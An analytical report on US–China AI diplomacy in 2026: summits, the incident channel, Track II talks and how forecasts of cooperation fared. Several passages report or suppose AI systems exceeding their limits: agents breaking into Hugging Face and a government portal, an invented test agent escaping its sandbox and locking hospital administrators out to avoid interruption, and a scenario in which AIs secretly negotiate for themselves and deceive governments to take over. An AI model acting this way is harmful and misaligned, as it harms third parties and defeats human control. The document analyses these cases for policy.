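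Two other Brookings authors, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, offer a different explanation in their commentary on the 2026 talks. They think each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This fits the record well, since both countries had published similar principles before 2023.

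The wording of the Lima statement is some evidence that the experts influenced it. Like their principle, it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American formula of 2022 was broader. But negotiators might well have arrived at the same sentence by cutting a long formula down to the part both sides could accept.

The Lima statement is therefore only weak evidence that the Track II dialogue mattered. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. If the chance of a statement was 80% with the dialogue's help and 60% without it, seeing the statement should raise their estimate to 57%. These figures are illustrative, but the change is small whenever the statement was fairly likely without the dialogue.

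### Three objections

Track II participants can't commit their governments to anything. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, considers this an advantage because officials have little time to develop ideas, and outsiders can explore them while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also makes the dialogue's influence harder to judge, since an official who used its ideas has no reason to say so.

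Unofficial agreements also often fail to become policy. Of the three principles that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams announced in April 2024, only the nuclear one appeared in both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting. In the same announcement, the teams suggested that the first official AI talks could look at shared vulnerabilities, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. Less than six weeks later, the officials arrived in Geneva with different agendas. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, has called that meeting "shambolic".

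Jiang (2026) gives an example from another field, a Track II dialogue in which American and Chinese experts warned that cyberattacks could affect nuclear command systems and cause a crisis to escalate by mistake. Their points did not show up in policy. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams went on meeting during the two years after Geneva, but these unofficial talks did not keep the official ones going.

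The third objection is that the organisers invite people who already agree. A scientist who thinks that AI will never escape human control is unlikely to attend a conference on preventing it, let alone sign the statement. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry less about existential risk than American safety experts assume, and more about social and political stability. That would explain why Chinese scientists signed red lines on runaway AI while their government was more interested in chips. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is less open to this objection because its members disagree on important questions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence.

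Experts from both countries held unofficial talks shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, according to Olcott, Leahy and colleagues in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*. Participants said that both sides worried about losing control of very powerful systems but that technological rivalry made it harder to agree on guardrails. Xiao said Chinese experts were disappointed by an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for both slowing AI development and restricting China's access to chips.

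### Influence or coincidence?

In London in April 2026, the IDAIS scientists asked states, particularly the United States and China, to work together against AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors. Four weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks, and Bessent said the talks would cover keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The timing doesn't show that the scientists influenced the agreement, because both sides may have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced ten days before the London meeting that had alarmed scientists and officials alike. Similarly, Americans who went to China that spring to discuss loss of control learned during their trip that AI was already on the summit's agenda, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

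The best evidence of influence would be dated documents, such as a memo from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that reached the White House or the Chinese foreign ministry before the nuclear negotiations began, and an early official draft that used the memo's wording. Testimony from the officials who negotiated the statement would also help, especially from the Chinese side, which has less reason to exaggerate an American think tank's role.

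A full list of the experts' proposals, including those governments ignored, would show whether governments adopt them more often than similar ideas that no dialogue discussed. The list would be more convincing if the experts published their proposals before officials took up the subject.

In the June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's centre proposed that the United States and China persuade other nuclear powers, including Russia, to adopt the Lima principle, and that they extend it to other strategic weapons. Trump, Xi and Putin had a good opportunity to act on the first proposal in Shenzhen that November, but apparently did not take it. The military AI agreement that Bessent described, which China has not confirmed, is closer to the second.

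## What did the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 produce on AI?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They signed nothing on AI and accepted no limit on developing it. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open.

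### Beijing, 14–15 May

After the Beijing summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump spoke of "standard guardrails" but named none, and The Next Web, a technology news site, called his remarks on Air Force One "less a substantive AI-policy announcement than a procedural signal". Neither government seems to have said when the dialogue would start or who would lead it.

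The Americans presented the summit mainly as a commercial success. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May advertises "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. The presidents also agreed to create a board for trade and another for investment, but these did not cover AI either. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the trade board was apparently for "non-sensitive goods", which left AI and advanced semiconductors to some other forum.

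Chips may have been more closely tied to the AI discussion than they first appeared. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, but The Next Web reports that Trump confirmed Nvidia's H200 chip was on the agenda along with AI guardrails. Shortly after the presidents' talks, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten major buyers, according to another Council on Foreign Relations article. Greer may have been referring to the controls as a whole, and Trump only to licences for the H200.

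### Washington, 23–25 September

The dialogue started a few days before Xi reached Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' lead trade negotiators, discussed AI during an eighth round of trade talks in New York. In Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry calls this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. That description excludes the Geneva talks of May 2024 because diplomats and security officials ran them.

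Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges on trade as "candid, in-depth and constructive", close to how the two governments had described the Geneva meeting. But Bessent and He far outranked the officials who met in Geneva and could commit their governments to much more, although neither specializes in frontier AI.

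The two presidents differed in tone on AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control". Both remarks are in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

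The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
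| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, uses the new term. The White House uses it for AI in general, which makes the difference less important. An "SI incident", for example, could involve an ordinary chatbot.

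The dates could cause more trouble for anyone scoring a prediction. A session in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. A session on 27 November would have fit the Chinese text, but would have fit the American one only if "by November" means by the end of the month. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted New York as the first.

Otherwise the texts match, and each government published its own. The promise of a channel is therefore a bilateral political commitment, better documented than anything on AI from Beijing or Shenzhen, but it isn't a formal agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on the Friday that the summit had ended without one, and the White House text published hours later did not change this.

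Neither government explained how the channel would work. The Arabic news site Arab48, in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), notes that the White House named no agency to run it, no procedure and no type of incident that would require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would tell the other.

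### Bessent in New York, Trump in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between them.

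The part about testing was new. Neither September text mentions it, and the Americans had gone to Geneva in 2024 only to compare views on risk. Bessent also said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, says he hopes the two countries will build it together, so it apparently did not exist yet. Much of the speech was about trade, and Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) quotes him as saying that the American economy had "grown too dependent on foreign supply".

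Nine days later Trump and Xi talked for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI without giving any details. Chinese accounts of the meeting mention cooperation on AI only in general terms, and China has not confirmed the agreement on military AI that Bessent described the next day. Neither side published anything about testing models or who would run the incident channel.

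It is also unclear what guardrails Trump would accept. At the same summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and added, "we have to watch it". An exchange of information could be consistent with both statements, but a joint rule restricting American companies would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to control.

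### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The Shenzhen summit took place in November, and Bessent had said that the two sides would discuss super intelligence there. People who followed the dialogue did not count the summit as the next exchange. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from a Taiwanese news group, reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. They were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism and working out the agenda and the list of participants, both in person and online.

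Three days later the Chinese magazine Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a photo caption that still listed the next dialogue for November. Abiri thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a subject close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had described in New York.

Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it. Postponement seems more likely, because both governments reported promptly on the talks in Geneva and New York, and a second session would have been an easy success to announce. But the 27 November date seems to rest on UDN's report, which does not quote an official from either country confirming it.

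No agency has said that it operates the AI channel, neither government has reported sending a message through it, and it has no publicly named working group. The two armed forces, by comparison, were working on their own crisis agreement at the same time. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Even so, a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after the September summit, was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

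Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Korea Times described it on 3 December as still days away, so this report does not cover anything it produces on AI.

### How an incident channel would have to work

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual line between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and consider the other's messages. The two leaders could use it because they already knew they were in a crisis. An AI incident may begin inside a company that doesn't understand what has happened, so a line between governments is only the last part of the system needed to handle one.

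In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials might learn of an incident from the newspapers. California requires incident reports, but they go to a state agency, not to the officials who would contact Beijing. China's rules on registering and testing models before release do not require developers to report what goes wrong afterwards.

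A company may need a week to learn that its own AI agents were probably behind an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company found out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, an American official with a working channel to China would have had nothing useful to send for a week.

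The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and the experts in VOA's article expect different ones. Triolo expects the trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

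Suppose AI agents from American companies break into 15 Chinese systems in a year and do serious harm in two cases. Triolo's rule would produce 15 notices and Chan's would produce two. Chan's rule would spare both governments 13 messages about minor incidents, but a company rarely knows on the first day how much damage its agent has done, and the Chinese might draw their own conclusions before the company was sure. Unauthorised access is easier to establish quickly. A possible compromise is a brief automatic notice for any unauthorised access, followed by a call between officials if someone confirms harm.

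Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government can admit an accident by one of its companies more easily than it can prove that it had no part in a criminal's attack. She says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, but not about most others, since presidents can do little to help close a security hole.

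Triolo thinks that answering a hotline would also require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions. The obvious candidate in Washington is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its Chinese counterpart is an association of research bodies, not a crisis desk. A government can also decline to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had a telephone link for such calls.

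Triolo believes a channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if it protects sensitive information. Chinese experts have worried that joint testing could expose such information, and American companies would have the same worry about their models. A report that is useful to the other side has to include details of what went wrong, which can help an attacker.

### An invented incident

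On a Friday evening in California, already Saturday in China, an American company is testing a new agent. A fault in the test environment lets the agent reach the open internet, where it looks for more computing power. Within two hours it is inside the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, where it locks out the administrators so they can't interrupt its work. Surgeons postpone operations, and engineers trace the traffic to cloud servers in the United States.

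Without a channel, Chinese officials have to guess whether they are facing American intelligence, a criminal gang that has rented American servers, or an accident. The people best placed to advise them work in the security services, whose job is to consider the worst case.

With a channel, events could go as follows. Three hours into the incident, the company finds strange activity in its logs and shuts the agent down. American law requires it to report within six hours, and it does so in two. A duty officer in Washington sees that the agent has entered a system in China, which meets the threshold, and sends a notice to Beijing. The notice includes the time of the break-in, the server addresses, when the company stopped the agent, and a contact for questions. The officer in Beijing passes the addresses to Chengdu, where engineers block them and start to restore the hospital's records.

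Then Beijing asks how the agent got in. It used an unknown flaw in a common database program. If the Americans explain the flaw, the hospital can fix it, but Chinese intelligence could exploit it against American hospitals that use the same software. If they refuse, the hospital remains exposed and the Chinese will wonder why they refused. The best option is probably to tell the software's maker, which can issue a fix to everyone, and to advise the hospital to take the database offline in the meantime. China has secrets to protect too, because describing the damage in full would reveal how weak the hospital's defences were.

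Beijing also has to decide whether to believe the notice. A bare denial would achieve little, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The notice is more convincing if it arrives before China complains, because an attacker who hoped to go unnoticed would have kept quiet. It is more convincing still if Chinese engineers can check it, for example if it lists a compromised server they had not yet found.

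American officials could likewise distrust a notice from Beijing about a runaway Chinese agent, because they already suspect Chinese AI models of being tools for cyberattacks. It would help if officials had exchanged trial messages before any incident, so that each side knew what a genuine notice looked like.

### Why the talks restarted in 2026

The May agreement to hold a dialogue and the September agreement to set up a channel need separate explanations, because some of the proposed causes occurred after the first agreement and before the second.

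| Possible cause | Date | May agreement to talk | September agreement on a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Could have contributed | Could have contributed |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems | From July 2026 | Too late for this known case | Could have contributed |
| The trade truce | Since October 2025 | Made talks easier | Supplied the negotiators |
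| The presidents' interest in good relations | Throughout 2026 | Could have contributed | Could have contributed |

Of these, Mythos, which had alarmed officials in both capitals, best fits the timing of the May agreement. It also helps explain why China changed its position. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, writes that Beijing had come to fear that American firms might develop powerful cyber tools and refuse to let China use them, while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics stayed exposed.

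A foreign company's hacking tool is a more familiar threat than the runaway AI that worried the Americans in Geneva, and Chinese officials can take it seriously without believing in superintelligence. The contributor thinks this threat gives China a real incentive to support "best practices" on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. But the contributor expects Beijing to keep deploying AI agents as fast as it can, since it also sees them as a chance to overtake the United States.

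The break-ins by AI agents came after the May agreement, so they could not have caused it, but they probably shaped what followed. One agent attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which shows that an accident in one country can reach a foreign government's systems. According to Arab48, Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups when he described the mechanism the two sides were discussing before the September summit, which is better evidence of the break-ins' influence than timing alone.

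The truce's contribution is harder to judge. It had held for more than six months before the presidents agreed to discuss AI, so it was not enough by itself. But it kept the trade talks going, and Bessent and He put AI on their agenda. The AI dialogue may now depend on those talks, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt it. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November, two days before the session that UDN had expected, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. Nothing published links the two events.

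Both presidents also had their own reasons to want friendly summits. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of export controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei says that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the Democrats took both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. His point can explain some of the warmth in Shenzhen but not the agreements of May and September, which came before the elections.

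The cyber threat probably did more than the wish for good relations to bring AI back into the talks, though the evidence is a sequence of events and a few people's testimony. An AI dialogue does give leaders something to announce without making concessions on chips or tariffs. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two countries could make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI, so Trump and Xi could have chosen soybeans if they had only wanted a friendly headline.

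### What they did not agree

Neither president offered to slow AI development. Trump said on 26 September, the day after the Washington summit, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he did not want to share its lead with China. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried in UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

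Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. VOA quotes him as reasoning that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He does think the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

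In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her demand was aimed at American laboratories, and neither government has put a joint pause on the dialogue's agenda.

The Commerce Department also tightened chip controls just before Trump went to Shenzhen, announcing a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. The Treasury under Bessent, who also leads the AI dialogue, helped to draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times.

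American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The H200 remained the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Bessent said they were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own.

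China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule for data centres but left its strongest measure suspended. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the trade truce ends.

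## How did predictions that the two powers would cooperate fare?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on its own AI development. Both people who expected cooperation and people who doubted it can therefore find support in the outcome. But few of the best-known texts predict cooperation. Most say what governments should do, and several say what governments would do if something else happened first.

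### Early texts

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) compares advanced AI with nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion happens when AI systems design better AI systems too quickly for people to supervise. Some writers had already called for regulation to slow the field, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. The paper's abstract doesn't mention a country, date or outcome, so it can't be scored as a prediction.

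Shulman and Armstrong (2011) went further, arguing that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The gain would be larger because nuclear deterrence already limits the harm that one more nuclear power can do, while an intelligence explosion anywhere could cause a global accident or give one state military dominance. Coordination would be harder because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which are easier to hide than uranium plants. Other states could also punish one that broke a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

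The claim that cooperation would bring large gains but be difficult to coordinate is hard to score because it fits almost any outcome, including both a treaty and the lack of one. One of its premises, that AI development is hard to detect, has weakened, since frontier models now need enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a group of researchers with computers.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility". He also predicted that governments would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic if they thought about the problem decades before strong AI was feasible. He reasoned that a country would lose little by delaying while there was still time to negotiate. His forecast can't be scored for these two countries because their governments didn't have the decades of preparation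 he had in mind. Biden and Xi first took up AI in 2023, when American companies were already trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Proposals that are not forecasts

In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. She wrote that she had no strong view on whether anyone should try any particular measure. She came closest to a forecast when she responded to the claim that the United States would regulate AI if it were not afraid that China would race ahead. If that was true, she wrote, China could propose that both countries slow down, "and the US would go along".

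China has not publicly proposed a mutual slowdown, and Trump has refused to slow American AI in any case. So the condition in Grace's remark was not met, at least under Trump, and her forecast remains untested.

Grace also described a kind of coordination that needs no agreement. Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar restrictions on human cloning and gene editing, and a Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. Governments might limit dangerous AI in the same way, each for its own reasons. This would not count as any of the six levels of commitment, because neither government would be promising the other anything. China's rules on testing models and California's rules on reporting incidents are a small step in this direction, though they mostly address different risks.

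*The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Grace's essay with making slowdown a far more popular idea among people concerned about AI risk. This is evidence that the essay influenced that community, but it doesn't show that the essay influenced a government. In April 2026, five weeks before the Beijing summit, Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) again questioned the common belief that coordination was infeasible, but did not predict that it would happen.

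Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more radical proposal in TIME magazine in March 2023. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for governments to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the computing power used to train any AI system, and lower the cap over time, with no exemptions for governments or militaries. He also called for immediate multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He did not predict that governments would do any of this, and there is no effective international treaty shutting AI down. Years later he told the New York Times that he would call his book on the subject a success if it helped produce one, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

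In Foreign Affairs in October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed that Biden and Xi discuss AI privately if they met around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, and that a group of American and Chinese scientists advise them. The presidents met at Woodside a month later and agreed to hold government talks, which largely matched the first proposal. But the article is weak evidence of foresight, because it gave no probability that this would happen, and the White House and Beijing were already preparing for a possible summit.

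Two later proposals recommended a treaty. A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post said that Trump and Xi "must sign an AI safety treaty" that would restrict development only when models came close to being able to cause global threats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, described a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The two countries would first make voluntary commitments, then test ways to verify how the other uses its chips, and finally sign a formal agreement and extend it to other countries. The incident channel could count as one of the voluntary commitments, but neither government has announced a joint test of chip verification.

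### Claims that can be tested

In June 2023, after meeting senior officials in China, Elon Musk said that Beijing would start to regulate AI. He was right, as China published rules for generative AI in July. But this was easy to predict because China's internet regulator had released a draft in April. The prediction was also about regulation inside China, not cooperation.

In July Musk told two members of the US Congress that China was interested in working with others on international rules for AI. Less than four months later, China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The endorsement supports Musk's claim only as far as a shared declaration can, and saying that China was interested in rules is much weaker than saying it would accept them. Musk also reported that he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party.

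Chinese scholars and officials have more often called for cooperation than predicted it. The South China Morning Post reported that Andrew Yao, one of the IDAIS founders, has said AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, which is a prediction about the technology rather than about diplomacy. In August 2024 Wang Yi agreed to a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", without a deadline.

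The most precise Chinese prediction came from the State Council, which announced in September 2026 that the next exchange in the AI dialogue would take place in November. It was probably wrong, since neither government appears to have reported a November exchange.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known conditional forecast in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He thought hopes for an early safety treaty were fanciful. He expected that if the United States were clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. China would then have little choice but to negotiate and accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. The passage is partly advice to Washington, but the claim about China's response is a forecast.

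"AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, appeared in April 2025. The United States and China make a deal in both of its endings. In one, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, keeps a large advantage in computing power and agrees to a treaty with China in July 2028. China's AI secretly negotiates for itself instead of for its government. In the other, the deal comes in 2029 and is a trick by AI systems that neither government controls.

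Neither date has arrived. Even if the two powers make a deal in 2028, whether the prediction was right will depend on what the authors were claiming, because a scenario describes one possible course of events without giving each step a probability. In the second ending, the treaty helps the machines take over, so that outcome would be a strange success for anyone who predicted cooperation.

### The shared-danger argument

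Many hopes for cooperation rest on the idea that rivals will come to the table once they can see a danger that threatens them both. The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI endangers both countries, whichever of them builds it.
2. Some event makes the danger visible to both governments.
3. Each government judges the danger to be greater than the prize for winning, and knows that the other does too.
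4. Neither government can remove the danger alone.
5. The two governments therefore agree on limits and keep to them.

At Bletchley in 2023, both governments accepted something like the first step in the argument for cooperation, but they did not then act as if they believed it. The Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly treated runaway AI as an academic question.

The second step has better support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical "warning shot" story in which countries shut down a dangerous AI system, recognise that worse could follow and agree to restrict the size of new training runs. The paper describes the story as plausible but not necessarily the most likely future. In 2026 something similar began to happen. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue a month after Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, and to an incident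 channel two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The channel lets the two governments warn each other about accidents, whereas the countries in the story restricted training to prevent them.

Singer wrote the day before the Beijing summit that both sides could now agree that the most extreme risks were real. He wanted narrow talks about how to test models, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He thought a grand bargain leading to a broad détente was "neither realistic nor desirable". The presidents agreed to a dialogue that week, and Washington now expects it to cover testing. Singer's modest expectations have therefore fared better so far than hopes for a treaty.

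The argument is weakest at the third step, since Trump still described AI after Shenzhen as a race to win. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that seeing the danger might not be enough, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that it could lose its economic and military power by falling behind.

Grace's essay shows how large the danger would have to be. In her simplest game, building weapons costs a country 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In a later version, any building also carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, in which case each country loses 10 and neither takes anything from the other. A country that builds alone then loses 1 on average, so neither wants to start. But if one builds, the other loses 10 on average by doing nothing and only 6 by building too.

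The best choice also depends on the chance of catastrophe. If Grace's other numbers stay the same, a country gains by building alone when that chance is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Above 90%, it should refuse to build even if its rival goes ahead. The exact thresholds mean little because Grace made up the payoffs, but under her assumptions two governments could both believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe and still find it rational to race.

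The fourth step is stronger for some dangers than for others. Neither government can keep hackers or terrorists from using a model the other country has released, so each needs the other's help. Either government could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by restraining its own laboratories, but it would still face the risk from the other country's laboratories.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow pursued Cold War arms control partly for strategic stability, but also to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world, which they feared could lead to war between them. The same motive can explain the American emphasis on keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The United States and China both want to limit who else has such models, whether or not they fear their own. If that is their main motive, they may cooperate against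 third parties for years without accepting limits on themselves.

### RAND's studies of the incentives

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a formal model to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefit of building AGI first. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and assume that one of two countries will build it. Each country chooses either a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

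A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows the average payoff to one country for a low and a high cost of catastrophe.

| What the two countries do | *c* = 5 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| This country accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
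| Only the other country accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

If the cost is 5, the country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. If the cost is 20, it does better by keeping the normal pace if its rival does, and by accelerating if its rival accelerates. In this model, recognising a greater danger makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

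This conclusion partly depends on how the model treats risk. It assumes that the first country to accelerate causes all the harm to both, so a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more risk than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration lowered each country's payoff by more than another 12 units, a country should keep the normal pace even against a racing rival.

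In Grace's essay, another reason to hold back is that a country's safety research may help its rival. In her spreadsheet model, half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the other. In one example, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. RAND's model does not include this effect.

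The RAND study also covers decisions that countries repeat until AGI arrives. In each round they earn ordinary returns from AI, *C* if both keep the normal pace and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round, and both countries stick to their choices, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

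With a cost of 5, the figure in square brackets is 7. To keep both countries restrained, the normal pace then has to earn at least 0.8 more per round than racing if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 7 more if the chance is 50%. With a cost of 20, the figure is −8, and both countries can stay restrained even if racing earns up to 0.9 more per round at a 10% chance, or up to 8 more at a 50% chance.

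As AGI gets closer, governments therefore have more reason to race if they care more about the prize, and more reason to restrain themselves if they care more about the danger. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, predicts that the race will intensify, contrary to the common assumption that shared danger will lead governments to cooperate as the technology approaches.

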